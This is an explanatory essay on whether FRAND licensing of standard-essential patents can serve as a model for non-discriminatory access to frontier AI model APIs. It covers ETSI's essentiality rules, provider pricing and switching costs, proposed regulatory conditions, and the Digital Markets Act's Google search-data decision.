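# FRAND patent licensing as a model for access to frontier AI

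## How essential patents are licensed and how frontier models are sold

FRAND licensing comes from technical standards. A company whose patent is needed to follow a standard promises to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, so manufacturers can adopt the standard without fear that the owner will shut them out. Several writers on competition policy now want a similar duty for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies control these models, and they also sell products that compete with the ones other businesses build on them. Whether the patent arrangement fits this market depends a good deal on what patent owners and model providers each sell.

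### Standards, essential patents and the FRAND promise

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different makers work together. The 5G standard, for instance, defines how phones and mobile networks exchange signals, so that one company's phone works with another company's masts. In mobile telephony, firms agree on these specifications through standards bodies such as the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). They contribute their own inventions, many of which they have patented.

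A standard-essential patent (SEP) is a patent that anyone who follows a given standard must use. An implementer is a firm that makes products using the standard and so needs a licence.

If a patent on a folding hinge costs too much, a phone maker can design a different hinge. It can't do the same with the radio, because a phone that doesn't encode its signals as the standard specifies won't connect to a 5G network. The company therefore needs permission for every essential patent in the standard, and those patents belong to dozens of firms. LexisNexis (2026), which sells patent analytics, ranks the top fifty owners of patents declared for the standard and estimates that 5G licensing is worth about $15 billion a year. Some owners, including Samsung, also make phones, so a phone maker may have to ask a direct competitor for a licence.

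The FRAND commitment is the owner's binding promise to grant that licence. *Mutually beneficial terms*, a chapter from WIPO, the UN intellectual property agency, explains "fair and reasonable" as the price that a willing licensor and a willing licensee would agree on, both acting in good faith and with adequate information. "Non-discriminatory" means that the terms should not put one implementer at a competitive disadvantage against another in a similar position. The two need not get identical terms, since a licence that covers more phones, lasts longer or applies in different countries can carry a different price. Some standards bodies write RAND instead of FRAND, but in practice lawyers treat the two as the same promise.

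According to WIPO, a FRAND commitment typically contains no royalty rate, no fixed payment terms and no method for calculating either. One pair of companies may agree on a fee per phone, another on a lump sum for several years, and a third on a swap of patents. All of these can satisfy the commitment if the overall value is comparable. Most people in the field accept that a range of prices can be reasonable for the same patents. This lets the parties find a deal that suits them, but it also leaves a lot of room for disputes. Courts in England and China arrived at quite different prices when each considered a worldwide licence between Samsung and its Chinese competitor ZTE.

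### How providers sell access to their models

A frontier model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called parameters, which the leading providers keep on computers they control. Customers get access through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends a request over the internet, and the provider's machines run the model and return the answer. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) point out in *AI Neutrality* that this makes the application developer the provider's customer, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can run and modify it without the model developer's servers.

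Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the same prices for the company's most capable generally available model. At these prices, a request that sends 100,000 tokens of documents and returns a 10,000-token report costs $1.20, with 80 cents for the input and 40 cents for the output. A business that sends a million such requests a month pays $1.2 million.

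These prices change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation for its previous model, lists prices of $10 and $50, and Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5.1. Both changes favoured the customer, but nothing about how API access works guarantees that future changes will.

Price is also only one of several things the provider can adjust:

- **Speed.** Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to two and a half times as quickly, at double the price.
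- **Limits.** OpenAI's *Compare models* gives customers of its most capable model between 1 million and 40 million tokens a minute, depending on their tier. The customer in the example above could send about nine requests a minute on the lowest paid tier and about 360 on the highest.
- **Version.** Anthropic followed Fable 5 with 5.1 and then 5.2, and an application that worked well on one version may need new tests on the next.
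- **Permission.** Fable 5.2 comes with safeguards that pass many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, and a customer with legitimate work in those fields has to apply for adjusted treatment.

Apart from price and permission, the terms of access concern quality of service, meaning the speed, reliability, rate limits and features that a customer gets. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, stress that outsiders can observe little of it. A customer whose requests have slowed since last month can measure the delay but cannot see its place in the queue or whether another customer has moved ahead. The provider can usually give a plausible explanation, such as limited capacity or the prevention of abuse, and it may well be true.

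Access can also stop altogether. Anthropic's page still has a notice that Fable 5 had become unavailable and a later one that the company had restored it. That interruption affected the model's customers generally, but in mid-2025 Anthropic cut off a single customer from Claude models: Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool used Claude by default. Windsurf got five days' notice, after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy it.

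As of December 2026, the leading providers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, cited by Ramzanali and Rajan, estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. OpenAI had held half the market at the end of 2023, so the ranking is still unsettled, though mostly the same companies have stayed at the top.

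Each of the three also sells first-party products, which are its own applications running on its own models. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) lists Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and its workplace tool Claude Cowork, and Google's use of Gemini in Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube. OpenAI has ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new models for ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API together. An independent startup with a coding tool could thus offer the new models on the same day as Codex, but it would pay OpenAI, its competitor, for every token.

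### A permission and a service

The phone maker and this startup both need something from a company that may also be a competitor, but they are buying different kinds of things.

Patents and the 5G specification are public, so a phone maker's engineers can read them and build a working radio before the company pays any royalties. The licence adds the patent owner's agreement not to sue. Granting one more licence costs the owner almost nothing beyond the time of its negotiators and lawyers. It requires no extra machines and takes nothing away from existing licensees, except perhaps some sales. The owner also cannot supply a slow or unreliable version of the permission, because the phone works equally well whatever terms its maker signed.

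An API customer depends on the provider to run the model. It cannot rebuild the model from the documentation, and if the provider cuts off service, the customer's product stops working or falls back on a different model. Each request also uses computing power that could have served someone else, so when demand exceeds capacity, the provider chooses which customers wait or go without. If a court ordered a provider to serve a newcomer, the provider would have to do ongoing work on machines that other customers also want to use, whereas a patent owner ordered to license a newcomer has to refrain from enforcing its patent against them.

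The difference in cost between sharing a patented invention and serving a model depends on how the model is used. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) described a business with high fixed costs for training a model and very low costs for running it. That makes a model look rather like a patented invention, expensive to create and cheap to share. The description still fits a single short question to a chatbot, but it is much less accurate for the work that providers now advertise. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to work on an engineering problem for days while coordinating hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, each handling part of the job. The cost of serving a customer who uses the model this way is not negligible. Even a request that costs little when machines are idle costs more when they are full, because another customer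 then has to wait.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how scarce computing power is at any given moment. The double price for fast mode and the caps on tokens per minute are consistent with rationing, but companies also charge more for speed because some customers will pay for it, and caps help prevent abuse. In the Windsurf case, an Anthropic spokesperson explained the decision partly as a matter of "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after Windsurf received its notice, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan also spoke of customers who would stay with Anthropic, and added that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Both reasons may have been sincere. A patent owner could have given the second reason for refusing a licence, but hardly the first, because licensing a patent does not use up capacity.

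Open-weight models fall between patents and hosted services. A company that downloads one supplies its own computers, so the developer's licence is mostly a permission, like a patent licence. Ramzanali and Rajan note that some developers, including Meta with its Llama family, require their heaviest users to sign licensing agreements, which could in theory favour some customers over others. But customers have to buy the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as a service.

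### Who wants to carry the duty over

Proposals to make providers treat a model's customers alike predate most of the products they would now cover. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek argued that governments had a case for requiring non-discrimination in access to foundation models, the large general models on which others build applications, because anyone shut out of them might be at a great economic disadvantage. In January 2026 Ramzanali and Rajan drafted sample legislation that would forbid providers from discriminating unreasonably among similarly situated customers, those alike in the respects that may lawfully justify different terms. Besanson and Celani proposed "FRAND-style non-discrimination" for such buyers, along with other duties, wherever evidence shows that a provider has become a gatekeeper. In May 2026 Ramzanali and Wheeler called for a ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed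 or quality of service.

Of these four proposals, Besanson and Celani's borrows most directly from patent licensing. The others draw mainly on electricity, railways and telephone networks, whose operators, like model providers, have to keep a service running. That comparison may suit API access better than patents do, but it doesn't settle what "fair and reasonable" in FRAND would mean for a model. No FRAND-style duty on model providers appears to be in force.

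The FRAND duty was designed for patent owners, who grant permission to use what an implementer can already build. It is unclear how much of that duty could govern frontier AI companies, which sell a continuing service on scarce machines and compete with the customers who depend on it.

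## What makes a patent essential, and whether any model is

A FRAND commitment covers a patent only if the patent is essential to the standard. Under ETSI's intellectual property policy (2022), a patent is essential if it is technically impossible to make, sell, use or repair equipment that complies with the standard without infringing the patent. If engineers could meet the specification with an unpatented method, the patent isn't essential, even if that method would make every phone far more expensive.

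Bekkers, Tur and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming inefficiencies in patent licensing*, give the example of a standard that requires a quasi-random code. One company may have patented a good way to generate such a code, but its patent is not essential if a free method also produces a code that satisfies the standard. ETSI makes an exception where patents cover every workable method, and treats all of those patents as essential even though an implementer needs only one. ETSI also judges the alternatives by the state of the art at the time of standardisation, so a workaround invented years later should make no difference.

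### How far to trust a declaration

Patent owners decide which patents to declare. ETSI expects a member that proposes a technology to identify any of its patents that might be essential if ETSI adopts the proposal, but doesn't require the member to search its portfolio. The proposal may still change or fail at that stage. Owners have declared more than 250,000 patents as potentially essential to some standard, according to *Essentieel of niet*, an account by the Dutch research firm Dialogic of a pilot project for the European Commission.

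Many of these patents turn out not to be essential. Bekkers and colleagues cite studies of the 2G, 3G and 4G standards in which 8 to 58 percent of declared patents were not essential, and as many as 82 percent for some individual owners. Studies that the Commission drew on in 2017 put the share at 50 to 90 percent, according to Kluwer Patent Blog's *What to expect from the European Commission's Group of Experts* (2020). The studies cover different standards, and the consultancies behind many of them don't publish their methods, so it is hard to say which range is more accurate.

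Some over-declaration is innocent, because a patent owner can't always know what the final standard will require. But owners also benefit from over-declaring. Companies told the Commission that negotiators tend to presume a declared patent is essential, which leaves a small manufacturer to check the claims itself.

Courts make the final decision on whether a patent is essential, but they have ruled on few patents. Most of the careful checking happens in patent pools, in which several owners license their patents together. Pools hire outside experts, usually from law firms, and spend an estimated €5,000 to €10,000 on each European patent. Competition law gives pools a strong reason to leave out patents that aren't essential, although a pool can charge more if it has more patents.

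Bekkers and colleagues tested whether a cheaper check would be good enough. They gave twenty patent examiners from six European offices a set of patents and the relevant 3G or 4G documents, without telling them that their answers would be compared with the decisions of patent pools. The examiners spent an average of 7.7 hours on each patent. In the 109 usable assessments, the examiners agreed with the pools 74 percent of the time. Agreement was 83 percent when the examiners also had the owner's claim chart, a document that matches each part of the patent to the standard, and 67 percent when they didn't.

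The examiners were better at recognising essential patents than at rejecting the others. They passed 83 percent of the patents that the pools had accepted, but also 38 percent of those that the pools had not. If a patent office used this method on 300 declared patents, of which only 100 were essential, the same error rates would lead it to approve about 83 essential patents and 76 that weren't. Real results might be better, since some of the rejected patents in the experiment had seemed good enough to their owners to submit to a pool. Even so, many results would still be open to dispute after a day of expert work on each patent.

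### Why models fail the technical test

Frontier models don't raise this difficulty, because they clearly fail ETSI's test. No technical standard requires a compliant product to use Claude, GPT or Gemini. A coding tool that replaces one with another may get worse, but it will still comply with the same standards. ETSI's definition of intellectual property also excludes trade secrets and confidential information, so it wouldn't cover a model's secret parameters even if a standard required the model.

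The case for a FRAND-style duty therefore has to rest on commercial indispensability, where alternatives exist but are so much worse, or so costly to adopt, that a business can't realistically use them. Patent specialists call a version of this idea commercial essentiality, and standards bodies differ on whether to accept it. Most prefer the technical test, according to JD Supra's *Disclosures of Essential Patents to SDOs*, and ETSI expressly rules out commercial considerations. FRAND for models would require regulators to adopt the looser commercial test and apply it to a market where the best product can change within weeks.

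### Whether a business could do without a particular model

Spending on model APIs is concentrated. Ramzanali and Rajan cite Menlo Ventures figures for 2025 in which the three leading providers, with Anthropic first, account for 88 percent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its ranking should be treated with some caution. In an April 2026 formal model that accompanies the policy paper with Celani, Besanson gives Anthropic 32 percent of enterprise use, OpenAI 25 and Google 20. The order is the same, and the lower numbers may come from an earlier survey.

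A large share doesn't make a provider irreplaceable, though. OpenAI's share fell by almost half in two years, which could hardly have happened if customers couldn't start with other providers or switch to them.

The leading models are also close in ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and the *Epoch Brief* of November 11 gave it a record score of 174, five points above the previous high, set by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so five points amounted to roughly four months of progress. On November 17, Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Two models with the same overall score can still differ a good deal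 on the task a particular product depends on, but it's hard to argue that either one is essential to businesses in general.

How hard it is for a customer to switch providers depends on how it built its product. Routing software such as LiteLLM lets an application send requests to different providers, and Besanson accepts that such tools weaken a provider's power over customers. Large companies already use more than one supplier. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had made Anthropic's Claude available across much of its 365 Copilot assistant by March 2026. Switching is harder for a company that has designed its product around one model's features or the amount of text that model can take in at once. It is harder still for a company that has fine-tuned the model (trained it further for its own purposes), because that work doesn't transfer to another model.

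The Windsurf case supports both sides of the argument over whether any model is essential. After Anthropic restricted the coding tool's access to Claude in 2025, some frustrated users left for Windsurf's competitors, so the other models evidently weren't good enough for them. But the product survived, and by January 2026, when Ramzanali and Rajan wrote about it, it offered more than twenty models from at least six developers, and its default was based on Claude.

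Open-weight models are the alternative that no provider can withdraw once a customer has downloaded one and has the computers to run it. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight field on one independent index on December 3, a month after its weights became public. This lag matters much more to some businesses than to others. A product that summarises contracts and worked well on a leading model earlier in the year can probably run on an open one now, but a coding tool whose customers compare it every week with Claude Code and Codex probably can't wait for open models to catch up.

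ETSI's exception for technologies with several patented versions suggests an argument for a duty to provide access anyway. If every adequate model belonged to a company that could refuse access, one could treat them all as essential, even though each customer needs only one. No standards body has applied the rule this way, and ETSI's version concerns technical necessity. But the argument would explain why the existence of three rivals doesn't rule out a duty. Under the same argument, none of the closed models would be essential if a good enough open-weight model existed, because anyone could run it, just as anyone can use an unpatented method.

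### Whether short leads matter

Some experts think that rivalry already protects customers as a duty would. A competitor may soon overtake the company with the best model, so that company can't impose harsh terms on its customers without losing them. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a market can have a "serial monopoly", in which companies take turns having the best model and each enjoys a monopolist's advantages for a few months after a major release. In a fast-moving field, they argue, a small head start can grow into lasting control. They add that if models became better than people at improving models, companies might stop taking turns.

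The eight-day gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra supports the experts who trust competition, because a lead that short gives a provider little time to exploit anyone. But the serial monopoly argument can hold even if the lead changes hands and the gaps are short. A startup that lost access to the best model in the month its customers were choosing a coding tool might not win them back when the next model came out. The argument is weaker for businesses whose customers sign up for years and care more about reliability than the latest score.

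As of late 2026, no single provider's model looks indispensable to businesses in general. But products such as coding agents probably need access to at least one of the three leading providers, and a particular provider can become indispensable to a customer that has built deeply around its model. That dependence gives the provider bargaining power, like that of a patent holder in a hold-up dispute.

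### Besanson's four conditions

Besanson's proposal avoids the word "essential" and would place a provider under duties when four conditions hold together. Applications must depend heavily on the quality of the model service. The provider must compete with its API customers across several kinds of product. There must be demonstrated discrimination, either in quality of service or through a restricted model. And customers must face high switching costs. Besanson scores each condition from 0 to 1:

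| Condition | Threshold | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic, coding tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the model service | above 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Vertical integration | above 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gap in quality of service | above 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | no figure |
| Switching costs | above 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Restricted models can also meet the discrimination condition another way. Besanson multiplies the capability gap by the share of paying customers who can't get the better model. The condition is met if the result is above 0.2 and the provider hasn't been open enough about the restriction.

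Besanson judges that Google and OpenAI meet all four conditions and that Anthropic's coding business needs watching, but warns that the firm-level numbers are illustrative. This matters most for the discrimination condition, which requires a measured gap. The figures of 0.27 and 0.20 come instead from an equation that predicts when a provider would profit from serving rivals badly. As of April 2026, nobody had measured the gap systematically in public data, so neither company has yet met the condition as the proposal words it.

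The other scores are also open to doubt. Besanson assigned the values for dependence and switching costs by judgement, and found that the ranking of providers stayed the same when the switching-cost score varied between 0.3 and 0.9. But a score of 0.3 would put any provider below the threshold of 0.5, so the verdict could change even though the ranking doesn't. Anthropic's coding business sits exactly on the threshold for vertical integration, yet Besanson counts that condition as met.

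A more serious problem is that the dependence score represents how much of an application's quality comes from the model service, not how much the application depends on a particular provider. Besanson puts the score at 0.7 to 0.8 for coding and 0.4 to 0.5 for creative writing, but a coding tool could score 0.8 and still work well enough with any of three models. Only the switching-cost condition directly concerns dependence on a particular provider, and it is one of the two conditions that rely on judgement. The proposal is a reasonable guide to where a regulator should look first, but a regulator would need measurements before imposing anything.

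### Where AI may get real essential patents

Some AI patents may yet become essential in the ordinary sense, though they would cover the technology around models. Software agents from different companies need common ways to exchange data and use tools. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open standards for this, had 305 member organisations by October 2026, less than a year after its launch. Alibaba, Anthropic, Hugging Face and OpenAI made new contributions to its projects that month. If a widely adopted standard required a patented method of passing messages between agents, the patent would be essential. A licence could still be free, since the owners of patents in some standards, such as Bluetooth and USB, charge no royalties.

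Official standards could have the same effect. The law firm CMS notes in *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) that the European bodies writing standards for the EU's AI Act have intellectual property rules that could lead to essential patents. Essential patents may cover AI hardware before they cover models. Scherer (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure emerges as next frontier for patent licensing* that patent owners and licensing executives expect data centres and AI devices to become the next big market for essential patents.

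Some of the patents closest to the models are now in a shared network. Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft launched the Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, in April. For an annual fee of $25,000, members get royalty-free licenses to one another's patents on foundation models and supporting software. Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, reported that IBM would supply about 60 percent of the qualifying patents, Microsoft 32 percent and Anthropic 0.3 percent. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI had not joined.

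Patent attorneys at Marks & Clerk see SAIL as the beginning of something like an essential-patent market without a standards body, and they expect questions about FRAND-like obligations to follow. The comparison is loose, because SAIL's licence covers patents based on their subject matter, whether or not anyone could build a model without them, and staying out of SAIL doesn't commit a company to FRAND terms.

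Even a licence to all of these patents wouldn't give anyone access to a model. A SAIL member may use the others' patented methods to build a model, but it still has to find the data, computing power and researchers. Anthropic doesn't owe it Claude's parameters or any capacity on the API. An independent coding startup would get even less from joining, because the licence excludes user applications, and it would still need OpenAI or Anthropic to keep giving it access to their models.

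## Where a FRAND duty comes from

A court would need a legal ground to order OpenAI or Anthropic to keep serving that startup. For essential patents, the ground is usually the owner's promise to a standards body. Legislators have also written FRAND duties into statutes, and competition authorities have demanded similar duties from companies that broke antitrust law or wanted approval for a merger. Model providers have made no FRAND promise, and it isn't obvious what would persuade them to, so a duty on them would more likely come from a statute or a competition authority.

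### From court orders to voluntary promises

American courts first used this kind of wording against companies that had abused their patents. In 1945 the Supreme Court approved an order requiring Hartford-Empire to license its patents on glassmaking machines to all applicants, at reasonable royalties and without discrimination. Pocknell and Djavaherian, in *The History of the ETSI IPR Policy*, describe how the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adapted the courts' language for its own rules. Since 1932 ANSI had decided case by case whether an owner's terms would avoid "monopolistic tendencies". From 1959 it asked for licences on reasonable terms, and from 1970 it also required those terms to be free of unfair discrimination. Patent owners thus accepted in advance a duty that a court might otherwise have imposed after years of litigation.

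Standards bodies had their own reason to ask for the promise, because competitors who meet to choose one technology and exclude the others risk breaking competition law. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for anticompetitive conduct by people acting in its name, and other standards bodies noticed the ruling.

ETSI faced the problem with GSM, the digital mobile standard that it took over in 1988 from an association of European postal and telephone administrations. A 1987 report for that association included a warning that a standard could give one supplier a "windfall" monopoly, especially if governments made the standard compulsory. ETSI first responded with a strict draft policy, under which any company that joined would have to agree in advance to license all of its future patents that turned out to be essential.

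Critics objected that a competitor could steer a standard towards another member's most valuable invention, and that the owner would then have to license it without having offered to. The European Commission wrote in 1992 that it preferred a system based on tried methods, and it later asked whether a compulsory advance commitment might break competition law. ETSI tentatively approved the draft in 1993, but the draft never took effect. On November 23, 1994, ETSI adopted a simpler policy that lets patent owners decide whether to promise a licence after they learn which standard needs the patent.

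A promise of API access to every future model would closely resemble the draft that ETSI gave up. The provider would commit before it knew what each model could do, how much computing power it would use or what harm a customer could cause with it. A promise covering only one model already on sale would commit the provider to much less, but that model might be out of date within months.

### What ETSI asks for and what it can offer

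Under clause 6.1 of ETSI's policy, when an essential patent comes to ETSI's attention, the Director-General gives the owner three months to promise in writing that it is prepared to grant irrevocable licences on FRAND terms. The promise is also irrevocable. The licences must at least let others make, sell, repair and use equipment that follows the standard, and use the patented methods. The owner may insist that anyone who wants a licence offer its own essential patents in return. Other parts of the policy bind later owners, so a company can't escape the promise by selling the patent.

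A patent owner can refuse to license on FRAND terms. If it does so before ETSI has published the standard, ETSI's General Assembly looks for a workable alternative that avoids the patent. If there isn't one, work on the standard stops, and the Director-General asks the owner to reconsider. A member that still refuses has to explain its reasons in writing.

ETSI can't force a patent owner to license, but an owner that refuses can lose a lot of royalty income. It might be able to charge a few manufacturers a high price for a radio technique outside the standard, but if the technique is in the standard, it can collect a smaller royalty on practically every phone in the world. While engineers are still choosing, another technique would often do the job, so the owner has to compete for a place in the standard, and promising to license on FRAND terms is a condition of getting one. ETSI would have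 much less leverage if it first asked for the promise ten years later, when every network already used the technique.

Most FRAND duties came from a bargain in which a patent holder promised to license on FRAND terms and a standards body such as ETSI included its technology in a specification. No organisation can play ETSI's part for frontier models. OpenAI can sell GPT-6.2 Astra without a committee adopting it first, and nobody can credibly threaten to write the model out of a specification.

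### Who can enforce the promise

A phone maker that wants a licence wasn't a party to the exchange between ETSI and the patent owner, but English courts let it enforce the patent owner's promise because French law governs ETSI's policy. French law recognises the *stipulation pour autrui*, a contract in which one party obtains a promise from another for the benefit of a third, who can then enforce it. In life insurance, for example, the insurer makes its promise to the policyholder, but the policyholder's widow can claim the money. In *Unwired Planet v Huawei*, the English High Court held in 2017 that a FRAND commitment works this way. ETSI obtains the promise for the companies that want to implement the standard, even though nobody can name them all in advance. The UK Supreme Court also treated the commitment as a contract when it decided the case in 2020. American courts reached a similar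 result under their own law in *Microsoft v. Motorola*.

The French lawyer Matthieu Dhenne builds a general theory on this idea in his book *A Contractual Theory of FRAND* (2026), which Thomas Cotter reviewed in Comparative Patent Remedies' *Dhenne on A Contractual Theory of FRAND* (2026). Dhenne distinguishes the technical standard, which makes implementers dependent on the patent, from the standards body's policy, which responds to that dependence, and from the individual owner's undertaking, which creates the legal obligation. He argues that courts should decide what the undertaking requires of the patent owner before they turn to royalty rates or injunctions. Competition law and patent law would have only a subordinate role. He also accepts that French contract law doesn't by itself give every court the power to set a worldwide licence, a limit that some courts have been less willing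 to accept.

On the competition-law view, the promise is mainly a way to control market power. Pocknell and Djavaherian take a similar view. The European Commission said in 1994 that it would support ETSI's policy only if the policy was compatible with the competition principles in its 1992 paper, and they conclude that courts should interpret FRAND in light of those principles. The EU's Court of Justice also relied on competition law in *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), holding that a patent owner who has promised FRAND licences can abuse a dominant position by seeking an injunction too soon.

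The historical documents are good evidence of why ETSI wanted a promise, but they don't show that the duty would exist without one. Both authors work in patent licensing, and their reading of the record, in which everyone gets a licence and royalties are modest, suits implementers. The competition-law account is the better explanation of why anyone thought of binding patent owners, but Dhenne's better explains why a particular owner is bound. For a 5G patent, a court can often reach the same result under either account, because the owner has made a written promise and usually has market power too.

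The choice of theory matters more for a model provider. If the duty comes from contract, a provider that has made no FRAND commitment owes only what it has agreed with its customers. If it comes from competition law, the duty could exist without a commitment, but someone would first have to prove that the provider was dominant and had abused its position. Neither theory allows a court to impose FRAND terms on Anthropic merely because its position resembles a patent owner's.

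### A statutory duty in practice

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes FRAND duties on companies that never made a FRAND commitment. It applies to gatekeepers, very large platforms that the European Commission designates for particular services. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to give rival search engines access, on FRAND terms, to data about what people search for and which results they see and click. Article 6(12) requires gatekeepers to offer business users FRAND conditions of access to their app stores, search engines and social networks. Gatekeepers must publish those conditions, along with a way to settle disputes outside court.

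Google's search data are the most developed example. Google had to comply from March 7, 2024, and it opened a licensing programme the day before, but hardly anyone took up the offer. According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), the data were on average four and a half months old when licensees got them, and they included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. That rule protected privacy, but it also removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. A small search engine most needs help with rare queries, because its own users don't supply enough of them.

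After two years of talks, the Commission opened formal proceedings in January 2026, and on July 16 it adopted a binding decision on what Google must do. The explanation runs to more than 300 pages. The decision changes almost every important term:

| Term | Google's earlier programme | The Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots with search | excluded | eligible |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | as fresh as Google's own where feasible, but at least 7 days old |
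| Privacy | at least 30 users with the identical query | rare terms removed, and each user in a group of at least 1,000 |
| Longest access | 3 years | 5 years |
| Price | based on the data's value | based on the cost of sharing, plus a limited return |

The cost of sharing covers preparing, storing and transmitting the data. Google may add a return on the capital it uses for this, up to its average cost of capital, which is roughly what its investors and lenders require. It normally can't charge for collecting the data, since it does that anyway to run its own search engine. The decision allows a further margin in exceptional cases, such as when the buyer's search engine is large enough to meet the gatekeeper thresholds. That margin can't exceed the operating margin of Google Search.

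To qualify, companies must also have offered a search engine in the EU for at least two years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment. They need at least 50,000 monthly users there, and an independent auditor must approve their safeguards before they receive the full data. An established AI company that added search to its chatbot a year ago would meet neither age condition and would have to wait.

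So AI chatbot providers can claim under a FRAND duty, but their rights are limited. The data may help them develop their own search tools, but they aren't allowed to use it to train general-purpose AI models or systematically copy Google's results. Google doesn't have to share its algorithms. A rival learns which pages people found useful, but gets no right to send queries to Google's search engine, let alone to Gemini. A duty of API access would go much further, because the provider would have to supply the working system.

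The duty has also been slow to produce anything. Google must begin sharing under the new terms in January 2027, almost three years after the obligation took effect (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Even that may change, because in late September Google challenged the decision in court and asked for its suspension (The News International, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*, 2026). Google argues that the requirements lack adequate safeguards and that users haven't knowingly consented (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). Rivals must pass external audits, but the search company DuckDuckGo asks who will check the costs that Google reports (Rijo, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, 2026). This is a serious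 gap because the price depends on those costs, and a regulator of model prices would face the same problem.

### How close the Digital Markets Act comes to models

The DMA applies only to a fixed list of services, which includes search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing but not generative AI models. The Commission has dealt with AI mainly where it involves a listed service. On the same day as the search decision, it told Google to open Android to competing AI assistants. This duty covers 11 Android features and goes beyond FRAND because access must be free, according to the interoperability part of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) notes that another decision that July, on Google's favourable treatment of its own services in search results,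 made no finding about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above those results.

ChatGPT may be the first chatbot to test the list. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That Act covers matters such as risk assessments and independent audits and creates no FRAND duty, but its definition of a search engine is nearly the same as the DMA's. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people using ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. The DMA's usual threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, alongside tests of business users and financial size.

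If the Commission designated ChatGPT's search function under the DMA, OpenAI would have to share search data with its rivals, and article 6(12) would protect the search engine's business users, which are mostly companies whose websites appear in its answers. A startup that pays for GPT-6.2 Astra through the API is buying a different service, so the designation would probably do little for it.

It might work better to argue that a hosted model is a cloud service, because customers buy access to shared computing resources. Article 6(12) doesn't currently cover cloud services, but Article 12 allows the Commission, after a market investigation, to extend an existing duty to other services on the list. In principle, the Commission could designate a model API as a cloud service and extend the FRAND duty to it without new legislation. The Commission hasn't proposed this, and a provider would surely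 contest both steps. It would be simpler for EU legislators to add models to the list.

### Two duties that came from remedies

In March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance in PC operating systems. Windows PCs and servers communicated through protocols that Microsoft kept largely secret, so competing servers couldn't work with them properly. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to disclose the necessary information on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Microsoft challenged the decision and lost in September 2007.

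The order didn't set a price, so the dispute moved on to what price was reasonable. According to the Commission's announcement of its later fine, Microsoft at first asked for 2.98 percent of a licensee's product revenue for the information and 3.87 percent for a patent licence. In May 2007 it cut these rates to 0.5 and 0.7 percent for sales in the European Economic Area, but left them unchanged elsewhere. In October it accepted a single payment of €10,000 for the information and 0.4 percent for an optional worldwide patent licence. A server company with €10 million a year in relevant product revenue would have paid €298,000 a year for the information under the original offer, and €10,000 once under the final one.

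The Commission objected that the earlier prices reflected Microsoft's market power more than any innovation in the protocols. In February 2008 it fined Microsoft €899 million for charging unreasonable prices until October 2007. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2012 but reduced the fine to €860 million. The case shows that an authority can hold a very powerful company to "reasonable" prices without setting a rate first. But competitors waited three and a half years for an acceptable price, and some may have lost customers for good by then.

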